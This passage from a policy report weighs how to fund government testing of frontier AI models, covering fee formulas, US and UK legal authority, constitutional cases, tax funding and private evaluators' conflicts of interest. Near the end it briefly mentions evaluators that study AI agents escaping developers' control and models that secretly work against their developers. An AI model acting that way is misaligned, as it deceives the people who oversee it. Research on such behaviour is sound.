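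The Commission appealed against the Meta ruling on November 20, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*, and by March 2026 both rulings were under appeal. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists 11 pending cases about fees, including challenges to the 2024 and 2025 bills. Google, Amazon, the fashion retailer Zalando and the adult site Stripchat had joined the litigation. Some of the newer cases challenge the use of a whole corporate group's profits, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

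Large companies will evidently go to court over a fee they can easily afford. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reported that Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024. AI developers would have just as many details to contest, such as whether revenue includes affiliates' sales or which year's accounts to use.

With five payers, a successful lawsuit could be much more damaging. If the largest developer in the example won a refund for one year, the testing body would have to return $48 million that it had probably already spent. To reduce this risk, lawmakers should apply two lessons from the European cases. They should define the measure of size in the law itself, or state clearly which kind of regulation must define it. They should also require companies to pay while a challenge is pending and let the agency correct an error in later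 bills. Despite the European lawsuits, every provider paid its 2025 fee on time.

### Help for new developers

Nuclear regulation offers a model for setting newcomers' fees. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to charge developers of advanced reactors an hourly rate less than half the standard one. For companies that haven't yet applied for a license, the discount ends on September 30, 2030, according to Power Magazine.

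Someone else has to pay for the overhead that these companies no longer cover. In the FDA's drug program and under the European formula, the other payers make up the difference. But for reactors, Congress excluded the cost of the discount, $19.4 million in 2026, from the total that the NRC must recover from fees, so taxpayers cover it. The NRC treats its fee exemption for nonprofit educational institutions the same way.

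Whether AI developers need such relief depends on the fee formula. If the law exempted the two smallest developers in the example from a pro rata fee, the other three would together pay only $4 million more, and their rate would rise from 0.08% to 0.083%. Under a flat fee, the same exemption would raise their bills from $20 million to $33.3 million each. A revenue-based fee already provides most of the relief, so a separate discount would add little and create another provision open to legal dispute.

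A new developer doesn't necessarily lower the others' fees. If a sixth developer enters with $5 billion in revenue and the budget stays at $100 million, the rate falls from 0.080% to 0.077%. But if testing the newcomer's models adds $5 million to the cost, the rate rises from 0.080% to 0.081%. Established developers would therefore gain little from keeping competitors out of the fee system or from bringing them in.

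### Foreign and open-weight developers

The European fee has reached companies based far outside the EU. Peers (2026) points out in *Digital Services Act* that nearly half of the companies with designated services are not American. They include the Chinese owners of TikTok, AliExpress, Temu and Shein. These companies serve millions of European customers directly, so they have a business there to protect. An American fee could probably reach a Chinese developer in the same way if the developer sold access to its model in the United States.

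The fee would be hard to collect from a developer that only publishes model weights for anyone to download. The testing body would still want to examine such a model, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. If these tests took up $20 million of the $100 million budget, the five paying developers would be funding tests of competing models.

When work has no obvious payer, the NRC either leaves the cost out of the fee total or charges a group with a reasonable connection to it. It leaves out general work on homeland security, for example, which cost $14.4 million in 2026. State regulators license all the existing disposal sites for low-level nuclear waste, so the NRC can't bill the sites for its own work on that waste. Instead, it adds a surcharge of about $3.3 million to the fees of the plants and other users that produce the waste.

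Under the first approach, Congress could use tax revenue to pay for tests of foreign open-weight models, which would lower the pro rata rate in the example from 0.08% to 0.064%. The second approach would charge companies that earn money by running the models for customers, even if someone else developed them. These companies are easier to find than the original developer, and they benefit from knowing whether a model is dangerous. But the charge would miss people who run the model on their own machines.

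Leaving the whole cost with the five developers would be simpler, and they might even agree to it, since an unfavorable report on a free competitor could help their sales. That incentive is a reason for caution, because companies that pay for tests of their rivals may press for more of them and for fewer tests of their own models.

An American developer that releases open-weight models may earn little from them, so it would owe almost nothing under a fee based on AI revenue, while a flat fee could lead it to stop releasing them. If the fee were based on group revenue, a large technology company would owe the same amount whether or not it released its models openly, so the fee wouldn't influence that choice.

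### Reserves and rates set for several years

A testing body can also collect too much. The European Commission planned to spend €58.2 million on fee-funded supervision in 2025 and spent €42.6 million. It hired 80 people for its work under the act that year, but later than expected, and it spent less than planned on outside services and technology. The Commission will use the €15.7 million surplus to reduce the costs it charges for in 2027. An AI testing body would probably have similar trouble in its first few years, because it can collect fees much faster than it can hire people who know how to test models.

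With so few payers, the body would do better to keep an early surplus until it had a reserve. A reserve of 14 weeks of operating costs, the top of the FDA's range, would be $27 million. If the largest developer left at the start of a year and paid nothing, that would cover its missing contributions for about 29 weeks. Covering the whole year would take $48 million, which the body could build up over four years by collecting an extra $12 million annually. This would raise the pro rata rate from 0.08% to about 0.09%.

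Setting fees for several years at a time would make bills more predictable, but lawmakers would have to choose what to fix. Suppose developers' combined revenue grows by 50% a year. A fixed rate of 0.08% would raise $100 million in the first year, $150 million in the second and $225 million in the third, whether or not the testers could use the extra money. If revenue instead fell by half after the first year, the same rate would raise only $50 million in the second, though the models would be no easier to test.

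A fixed budget, adjusted for wages, computing costs and the number of models, would match the amount of testing work more closely. If revenue grew by 50% a year and the budget stayed at $100 million, the rate would fall to about 0.036% by the third year. The law could also divide the budget among developers according to their average revenue over three years, so that one unusually good or bad year didn't suddenly change everyone's bill.

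Collecting fees in advance can provide some of the protection of a reserve. The European Commission collects its fees by December 31 for the following year's costs. If a testing body did the same, a developer that left in March would already have paid for the rest of the year, and the body would have nine months to recalculate the other developers' bills.

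## Would a fee need a new law, and could the testing body keep the money?

A compulsory fee to pay for model testing would need new legislation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Existing US law may already allow the government to charge developers for tests they request. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, can charge outsiders for some technical services and keep enough to cover its costs, though it is unclear whether AI evaluations are among those services.

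### What agencies can charge for under existing law

The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 lets the heads of most federal agencies set fees by regulation for a service or "thing of value". The Act, codified as *Fees and charges for Government services and things of value*, requires each charge to be fair and allows it to reflect the government's costs, the value to the recipient, the public interest, and "other relevant facts". Taken literally, these criteria would let an agency charge almost anyone.

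The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading in *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had calculated that regulating cable television cost it $1,145,400 a year. It divided the cost among cable systems at 30 cents per subscriber, or about 0.5% of their subscription revenue. Members of Congress had pressed the FCC to cover all its costs this way, but in committee reports, not in a law. The Court ruled that the FCC could not pass on the whole cost of supervision, because some of that work must have benefited the public "unless the entire regulatory scheme is a failure".

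The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished a fee from a tax. Congress can tax people according to their ability to pay, whether or not they get anything in return. A fee follows a voluntary act, such as applying for a broadcasting license, and pays for a benefit that the rest of society doesn't share. In a companion case, *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power Company*, the Court limited the 1952 statute to measurable services that give an identifiable recipient a special benefit.

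CAISI would be copying the FCC's cable fee if it divided the $100 million budget from the earlier example among five developers by revenue. The center has assessed GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI couldn't use the 1952 statute to bill Z.ai unless the company had asked for the work. A developer that requests a test is a better candidate for a fee because it learns about flaws it can fix before release. CAISI would find it harder to justify charging for the parts of a test that serve only the government, such as comparing American and Chinese models.

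These limits apply to agencies acting on their own. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in a separate opinion that he had no doubt Congress could authorize yearly charges like the FCC's. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1989, when it unanimously upheld safety fees that Congress had told the Department of Transportation to collect from pipeline operators. In 1993 Congress gave the FCC explicit power to charge yearly regulatory fees, and cable companies now pay one for each subscriber.

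### When Congress treats a fee as a tax

Congress defines a fee more broadly in its own procedures. Saturno (2022), in *Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections*, explains that the payers must either benefit from a program or be regulated by the agency, and must have a reasonable connection to the work they fund. The House may treat a charge as a tax if it could raise more than the work costs or if the connection is weak.

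Classifying the charge as a tax rather than a fee would change who controls the bill. In the House, tax measures go to the Ways and Means Committee, while a fee goes to the committee that handles its subject. The Constitution also requires tax bills to start in the House, and the House can send back a Senate bill that breaks this rule.

A charge on frontier developers that only covered the cost of testing their models should qualify as a fee rather than a tax. Thomas's levy on computing power would be easier to challenge, because cloud companies would pay for tests of models they may not have helped build. Congress could still pass the levy as a tax, but the tax committees would then have a say.

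### Who gets to spend the money

An agency that can charge a fee can't necessarily spend it. By law, an official who receives money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury unless another statute provides otherwise. GAO explains that the rule protects Congress's control over spending by keeping agencies from adding to their budgets from outside sources.

Fees that rest only on the 1952 statute therefore go to the Treasury. The Coast Guard, for example, sets its charges under that statute and pays the proceeds into the general fund. If CAISI did the same, developers would pay for tests, but CAISI couldn't hire another evaluator unless Congress also raised its appropriation.

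Congress has made many exceptions. GAO's *Observations on Agency Spending Authorities* sorts the arrangements into four types, which would have very different results for a testing body that collected $40 million:

| Where the money goes | Existing example | What the testing body could spend |
|---|---|---|
| To the Treasury for general use | Penalties collected by some financial regulators | Nothing, unless Congress appropriated money separately |
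| To the program, but only after Congress releases it | FDA drug fees | The amount in the yearly appropriations act |
| To the program, for immediate use | National Park Service fees | All $40 million |
| A combination of these | Drug Enforcement Administration fees on firms that handle controlled drugs | Part of it, depending on the law |

Saturno explains that an agency can spend "offsetting collections" without further action by Congress, whereas "offsetting receipts" generally need another law to release them. The wording of a fee bill decides which category the fees fall into. Offsetting collections would let evaluators keep working when Congress failed to pass a budget. Offsetting receipts would give Congress a yearly chance to question how the testing body used the money, but would make the body's income less certain.

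In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill from Representative Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Authorizing funding means only that Congress may appropriate the money later. CAISI would still need separate authority to charge developers and keep the fees.

### What NIST could charge for today

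NIST has stronger powers than most agencies to charge fees and keep the money. Under the U.S. Code's *Service charges*, the Secretary of Commerce "shall charge" for services that NIST performs for outsiders, unless a waiver would better serve the government's interest. NIST can put these receipts into a working capital fund and use them to cover its costs, including overhead, according to the U.S. Code's *Working Capital Fund* (2023). Any profit goes to the Treasury, except money needed to make up earlier losses or replace equipment and inventories.

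NIST charges in this way for calibration, which means checking the accuracy of a customer's measuring instruments. It also runs a voluntary accreditation program, in which laboratories pay NIST to assess whether they are competent to carry out particular tests.

One could reasonably argue that a requested model evaluation is also a chargeable service. NIST's founding statute, as amended, lets it develop ways of testing "systems", study computer systems, and serve companies whose work requires standards. But Congress wrote the provision on outside customers with measuring instruments in mind. CAISI also tests models mainly to inform the government, so a court might decide that the government, not the developer, is the customer.

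Even if the argument succeeded, the power would cover only part of CAISI's work. For an evaluation that cost $500,000, including overhead, NIST could charge the developer that amount and keep it. If it charged $600,000 to help pay for tests of foreign models, it would normally have to give the extra $100,000 to the Treasury.

NIST could also take money through a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can keep funds the partner contributes. Such an agreement would suit a joint project on how to measure loss of human control, but it fits a routine check of a finished product less well because the partner helps decide what to study. NIST can also agree to keep some commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years.

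The U.S. Code lets NIST accept "cash donations, and donated equipment from industry", so a developer could give CAISI money or processors without new legislation. Donations are the easiest route legally but the worst for independence, because the developer would control the amount.

Accreditation fees would be legally safer. If private evaluators had to show NIST they were competent, they could pay for that assessment as other laboratories do. But the fees would cover only the assessment of evaluators, so CAISI would still need other funding for its own tests.

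### The price of charging for a voluntary test

None of these powers allows the government to make a developer submit a model. When NIST announced new testing agreements in May 2026, it did not mention payment.

If CAISI charged $500,000 per test and developers submitted 12 models a year, it would collect $6 million, a large addition to its reported $10 million budget. If the fee led developers to withhold four of those models from testing, CAISI would lose $2 million of that income and the chance to examine those four before release.

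A $500,000 fee alone wouldn't deter a company with billions in revenue from taking part. But a developer that pays can ask for a fixed scope, a delivery date and confidentiality, and can object when evaluators want more time. Developers can already negotiate over access, and a fee would give them another reason to do so. The Secretary of Commerce would therefore have good grounds to waive the fee as long as testing is voluntary.

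### Would a permanent fee be constitutional?

Congress could avoid these problems with a law that requires developers to pay and lets the testing body spend the money every year without another vote. Two recent Supreme Court decisions suggest that such a law would survive a court challenge.

The first concerned the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, instead of from yearly appropriations. Its director requests the amount needed, up to a legal cap. Payday lenders argued that this violated the constitutional rule that money can leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. In May 2024 the Court rejected the argument 7–2. It held that an appropriation need only be a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for spending it. A permanent fee law for AI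 testing could easily meet that standard.

Winning the case didn't protect the bureau's budget. In February 2025 its acting director requested no money for the following quarter, and that July Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half. Requiring the agency to collect an AI fee each year, instead of leaving the decision to its head, would reduce the first risk, but Congress could still change the law.

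In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the way the FCC raises money for telephone and internet service in poor and rural areas. Telecommunications companies pay a share of their revenue, and the FCC adjusts the rate every quarter. The challengers argued that Congress had handed over its taxing power by setting neither a rate nor a maximum. The Court held that Congress had limited how much the FCC could collect by requiring contributions "sufficient" to support the program and describing what the program was for.

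The FRONTIER Act uses similar language for its registration fee, which must be "sufficient to offset" the cost of registration. A broader testing fee could follow the same approach if the law specified who had to pay and what work the money would fund. The three dissenters thought Congress should have set a rate or a cap, so a maximum fee in the law would offer some protection if the Court later changed its mind.

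### A private body raises harder questions

The FCC uses a private company to estimate how much money its program needs and to send out the bills. The challengers in *Consumers' Research* objected to that too, but the Court accepted the arrangement because the FCC makes the final decisions. By the same reasoning, a private AI testing body could draft its own budget if a government agency had real power to change it. Thomas's proposal seems to meet that condition, since it requires the supervisor to approve the budget.

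The testing body's power to punish companies is more of a problem than its power to bill them. Congress generally can't give private parties coercive authority without keeping government control over how they use it, as the Cato Institute pointed out in an August 2026 article on proposals for an AI version of FINRA. If developers needed the body's approval to release a model, expulsion or a failed test could keep an important product off the market.

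A federal appeals court applied this principle to FINRA in November 2024. It ruled that FINRA could not expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the firm would probably succeed in arguing that such expulsions gave a private body too much unsupervised power. An AI testing body might likewise have to wait for a government agency before blocking a model. Unless the agency could act immediately, the wait would weaken the testing body most when a model was urgently dangerous.

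The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally opposes regulation, raises a separate objection, that FINRA enforces federal law although its leaders aren't appointed the way the Constitution requires. The Constitution requires the president, a court or a department head to appoint officials who exercise significant government power, and the most senior ones need Senate approval. The objection would also apply to an AI body whose board wrote binding rules, no matter how many of its members came from outside the industry.

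Supporters could avoid much of the legal difficulty by starting with voluntary membership. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, an opinion article in favor of the idea, notes that Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983. It calls a similar step for AI the "constitutional hinge". But a voluntary body couldn't rely on compulsory fees, so securing its funding that way would raise the constitutional questions.

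In *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, sees a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). His reasons are that the government has less AI expertise than the companies, its rules change slowly, and other countries might trust an independent body more than one run by Washington. But he warns that earlier experiments with supervised self-regulation failed in recurring ways, and that supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers. A fee-funded government agency would avoid the problem of giving power to a private body, but it would need another way to address the shortage of experts.

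### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the rule against charging without Parliament's consent goes back to the Bill of Rights of 1689. In 1921 the courts applied it strictly to a wartime official who had allowed a dairy company to buy milk only if it paid a charge of twopence a gallon. The company had agreed to pay, but the courts held that the charge was an unlawful tax because no act of Parliament authorized it. Without such an act, ministers couldn't make a payment to AISI a condition of releasing a model, even if developers accepted the terms.

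It is less clear whether a fee for a truly optional test would need a new law. In 1991 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a London council couldn't charge property developers £25 for an informal meeting about their plans. The council had no duty to offer the meetings, but it still needed a statute that allowed the charge. Councils have only the powers Parliament gives them, whereas ministers have wider freedom to make contracts. AISI is part of a government department, so it might be able to sell a test by agreement. Treasury guidance still generally expects departments to have legislation before they charge for public services.

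Money that a British government department receives normally goes to the central government account unless the department has authority to keep it. A fee law would therefore need to cover both charging the fee and keeping the money. Parliament has already authorized Ofcom's online safety fees.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission's AI Office much stronger testing powers than CAISI or AISI has. The office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is following the law or to investigate serious risks that could spread across the EU. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

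The EU's AI Act doesn't let the AI Office charge developers for its evaluations of their models, so public budgets cover the cost. Developers of models that the act classes as posing systemic risk must pay for their own testing, but that money doesn't go to the AI Office. The Commission can't extend its Digital Services Act fee to these evaluations either, because that fee covers only supervision under that act. EU lawmakers would have to add a fee to the AI Act.

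## How does a fee compare with paying out of general taxes?

Taxpayers already fund CAISI, AISI and the EU's AI Office, so tax funding has a track record. CAISI in the US and AISI in Britain do similar work, but AISI has several times the money and more influence within its own government.

### What taxpayers spend on testing

CAISI had about $15 million for 2026. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, $10 million came from that year's appropriation. The other $5 million was half of a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from a federal fund for modernizing government technology. Congress's explanatory statement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, gave the center "up to" $10 million, so it could receive less. Congress didn't settle the figure until January, more than three months into the fiscal year.

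AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The eightfold gap mentioned earlier probably leaves out the loan. Either ratio puts AISI's budget at $80 million to $90 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That increase is more than ten times what CAISI had for 2026, though it may cover several years.

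Congress had not settled CAISI's 2027 budget by the end of November. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the administration asked for an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered up to $15 million, part of which would have to fund grants for securing AI chips and verifying their location. The Senate's plan lists $1.1 billion for all of NIST, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans).

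Until Congress agrees, agencies continue at existing funding levels under a temporary law that expires on December 11. A senator on the Appropriations Committee expected another extension to run until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so CAISI could have less money in the first months of 2027 than it had the year before.

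### What a larger center would cost

Proposals for CAISI's yearly budget range from $20 million to more than $150 million:

| Proposal | Yearly amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Roughly the present center, from 2027 to 2032 |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million | Basic tests for the main risks |
| Administration's 2027 request | $28 million | More testing, and study of Chinese models |
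| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million | An enlarged center that also advises the president in emergencies |
| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million | Everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of CAISI |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | A center that also licenses private evaluators |

Staff costs make up most of the Institute for Progress estimates. The institute assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee and a total cost of about $350,000, including benefits and overhead. Members of AI evaluation organizations advised on the figures. They know the work well, but they may favor a generous budget for their own field.

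The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes spending another $155 million to $275 million to set up its enlarged center, including a computing facility secure enough to resist attacks by foreign governments. Some tests require a full copy of the model, and a government building holding copies of several companies' models would be an obvious target for spies.

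Representative Obernolte, who sponsored the $20 million bill, called that amount "insufficient". According to Roll Call, he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that bars bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriators, currently $20 million. The $100 million figure comes from a broader draft that Obernolte wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Most Democrats objected to the draft's limits on state AI laws, and their opposition left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

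### The case for taxes

Most of the benefit of a test goes to people who don't pay the developer. If CAISI finds that a new model can break into hospital networks, hospitals can fix the weakness before criminals get the model. Nobody can charge each patient for that protection, and governments usually pay for such benefits out of taxes.

The argument for a fee is that developers create the danger and should pay to measure it, as polluters pay to clean up. This supports charging a developer for tests of its own models, but gives much less support to charging American companies for studies of Chinese models, which the administration's 2027 request would also fund. Taxes can pay for those studies without anyone having to decide who owes the money.

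With tax funding, developers would also have no bill to withhold or dispute. They can lobby Congress over CAISI's budget, but so can anyone else, and the budget wouldn't shrink if a developer left. The government wouldn't need a revenue threshold or a fee formula, so it would avoid lawsuits like those Meta and TikTok brought against the European Commission.

The public could easily afford the testing. The full $84 million version would cost about 25 cents per American per year, and the Institute for Progress compares it to the price of one F-35 fighter jet. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year. The case for fees therefore depends on Congress being unwilling to spend the money.

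### Small budgets that arrive late

An uncertain budget makes hiring difficult. At $350,000 per person, the difference between $10 million and $28 million is about 51 technical staff. A manager who won't know until February which amount to expect can't offer those jobs before then, and the best candidates probably have offers from AI developers.

The administration could find some money elsewhere. NIST could move funds from its laboratories, and the Commerce Department has a fund for one-time expenses. But the 2027 request that would raise CAISI's budget would also cut NIST's laboratory programs from $844 million to $729 million, so a transfer would take money from research teams whose budgets were already shrinking. Federal agencies could also buy evaluations from CAISI, as the Pentagon might for a model it planned to use. The Institute for Progress considers such purchases too small to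 sustain even its limited version of the center.

Congress can also approve money that an agency never spends. In November the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described growing concern in Congress about science agencies that delayed, redirected or failed to spend their funds. Fees would not automatically solve this, because the White House budget office normally also controls when agencies can spend fee income.

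AISI shows that taxes can fund a large testing body if the government wants one. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. The comparison is rough, since CAISI may report some findings only in secret, but we would expect this difference if a bigger budget pays for more thorough testing.

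Britain's latest funding increase followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Tax funding tends to follow public concern, so it may fall again in a quiet year even if models have become more dangerous. A fee based on the cost of testing would depend less on public concern.

### Would fees have protected CAISI in 2026?

According to Transformer, the administration interfered with CAISI several times in 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

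CAISI's work also had little influence on major government decisions. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before export controls took it offline, but the outcome depended less on the results than on a contest among White House officials, the Treasury secretary and business leaders.

Developer fees probably wouldn't have prevented any of this. The president's power to remove an official doesn't depend on who pays the official's salary, and a department that runs a website can delete a page from it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a separate source of money, but its acting director still requested none from it.

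Fees could have helped indirectly if the companies that paid them had defended the center. But developers compete with one another, and some may have been glad to see a former Anthropic researcher leave. Not all of them would have objected to the halt in publishing either, because developers with bad results would rather keep them private.

A badly written fee law could give a hostile administration another way to punish companies. If officials could waive fees or decide which models needed extra testing, they could favor some companies and raise the bills of others. A formula written into the law would limit that power.

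A legal duty to publish would have protected CAISI's reports more directly, and Congress could attach one to either a fee or an ordinary appropriation. The AI Security and Innovation Act would at least establish the center in law, which Transformer expects would make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of. The act would also commission a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more powers and money.

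AISI has faced interference from a foreign government rather than its own. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked developers in September to withhold models from AISI. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, and a British fee would not have changed that.

### What happened at the FDA in 2025

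The FDA has both fee-funded and tax-funded staff. In 2025 the government cut its workforce and then shut down for 43 days. In February the agency dismissed many recently hired employees, including medical device reviewers in a program partly funded by industry fees. Device makers protested, and within about a week the agency was asking many of those reviewers to return.

In April the health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said it had spared drug reviewers and inspectors, and reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for the drugs approved that year. But the cuts also reached the FDA's tobacco center, which gets its whole budget from fees on tobacco companies, and the center's director lost the post.

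Fees alone therefore didn't protect jobs. Device makers need the FDA's permission to sell most new devices, so they defended its reviewers. Tobacco companies had much less reason to defend a regulator that restricts their products. AI developers would probably behave like device makers if they couldn't release a model until the government had tested it, and more like tobacco companies if a test could only bring them bad publicity.

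The shutdown, from October 1 to November 12, gave fee-funded work a clearer advantage. Drug reviewers kept reviewing applications they already had, using fees left over from earlier years. The government's plan kept about 86% of FDA staff at work, but those who depended on new tax money could do only certain tasks, mainly ones needed to protect life or property, such as responding to disease outbreaks. Longer-term food safety work had to wait.

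However, the FDA couldn't accept new applications that required a 2026 fee, because Congress hadn't yet authorized it to collect that year's fees. A company that finished its application on October 2 had to wait until the government reopened, even if it was ready to pay.

If a 43-day shutdown began on the day a developer submitted its model, the White House framework's window of up to 30 days could pass before CAISI's staff returned, and the model could be released before they tested it. A reserve of 10 to 14 weeks' costs, like the FDA's, would keep them working if the law let CAISI spend it without a new vote. The law would also have to let CAISI accept new models during a shutdown, as well as finish tests already under way.

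### Splitting the cost

Taxes could pay for research and standards while developers paid for tests of their own models. This would keep industry money out of standard-setting, as Nguyen and colleagues want, and charge each developer for the work most closely connected to it. The Institute for Progress breaks down its $84 million estimate in enough detail to show roughly how such a split would work:

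| Work | Direct cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 47% |
| Running tests and following AI progress | $13.7 million | 26% |
| Sharing results and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 20% |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 7% |
| **Total** | **$52.0 million** | **100%** |

The other $32 million pays for managers, support staff, contractors and computing. If each kind of work is assigned its share of those costs, running tests and following AI progress costs about $22 million a year. In the earlier example of five developers with combined revenue of $125 billion, a fee covering that amount would be about 0.018% of revenue, less than a quarter of the rate needed for the full $100 million.

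That would leave taxpayers to pay $62 million, more than twice the administration's 2027 request. The $22 million estimate for developers is also too high under this split, because it includes tests of foreign models and research on how other countries use AI. The mixed model would therefore work only if Congress provided much more money.

If Congress paid too little, CAISI could afford to run tests but not to write new ones. The FDA had a similar imbalance in PDUFA's first decade, when fees expanded drug review while safety monitoring fell behind. The Institute for Progress expects tests to last for many years before they need major changes, which would reduce the problem, but many tests have already become too easy for AI models within a year or two. A fee-funded team might give the newest models tests that no longer measured their most dangerous abilities.

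Congress could instead count the development of tests as part of testing. Fees would then cover about $62 million, leaving about $22 million to come from taxes, which is closer to what lawmakers have been willing to spend. But developers would be paying for the design of the tests run on their own models, and could press for a say in it when the fee law came up for renewal.

Britain is combining public money with company support for a related project, a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The government will put in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If the companies' support is voluntary, they could end it more easily than they could refuse a compulsory fee.

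A bill in Congress, the EPIC Act, would give CAISI a similar option by creating a foundation that could accept money from industry and charities. The Institute for Progress proposes using the foundation for fellowships and joint projects, while appropriations continue to fund CAISI's core work. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using the foundation if Congress provides too little money. Donors would have the most influence in that situation, because CAISI would have the fewest other sources of funding.

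### If Congress cuts taxes as fees rise

Once developers pay fees, lawmakers may see less need to spend public money. Suppose Congress gave CAISI $28 million a year and fees added $22 million, for a total of $50 million. If Congress then cut its share to $10 million, the total would fall to $32 million. Developers would be paying $22 million a year, but CAISI would have only $4 million more than it had before the fees.

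An AI law could copy PDUFA's rule against replacing appropriations with fees, but the minimum under that rule depends on what Congress spent in a chosen base year. If the law used CAISI's $10 million appropriation for 2026 as its base, the cut in this example would be legal. To prevent the cut, the law would have to use the higher amount.

Under PDUFA, the FDA loses its fees if tax funding falls too low. That rule may also work poorly for AI testing. Drug companies need reviewers, so they have a strong reason to oppose cuts. But while AI testing remains voluntary, a developer might welcome a cut that canceled its fee and weakened the tester.

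Congress could reverse the rule and let fees rise automatically to replace any tax money it withdrew. That would keep testing funded, but it would also make it easy for lawmakers to cut tax funding and gradually move the whole cost onto developers. Drug-style protection would make sense if developers had to pass a test before release, because they would then need a well-staffed tester. If testing were voluntary, automatic increases would be safer for the testing program, with a maximum rate set in law to limit how much of the cost Congress could shift to developers.

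## What happens when developers pay private evaluators directly?

A developer can also hire a private evaluator directly, without a fee law or public money. Illinois will soon require yearly independent audits, and a bill in Congress would require them nationally. But some of the best-known evaluators of frontier models refuse developers' money, and their experience suggests that payment is only one source of a developer's influence over evaluators.

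### Which evaluators take developers' money

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, has not accepted funding from AI companies. Donations pay for most of its work, and it also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations from employees of frontier developers.

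METR accepts a lot of free model use from developers, who normally charge for each token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. A long test of an AI agent can use millions of tokens. Barnes listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) similarly refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, but it accepts credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. It took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched AVERI in January 2026. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he complained that nobody forces AI companies to work with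 outside experts.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, charges for its work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says it generally asks for a market price until the field develops something better. It turns down work if payment depends on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

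Those rules don't mention product sales. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It has raised money from investors and is building tools to monitor AI agents. It plans to offer the tools first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, so a developer could be both a customer for Apollo's software and the subject of its evaluations. Accounting firms had a similar conflict. Enron's auditor earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it, and after Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit.

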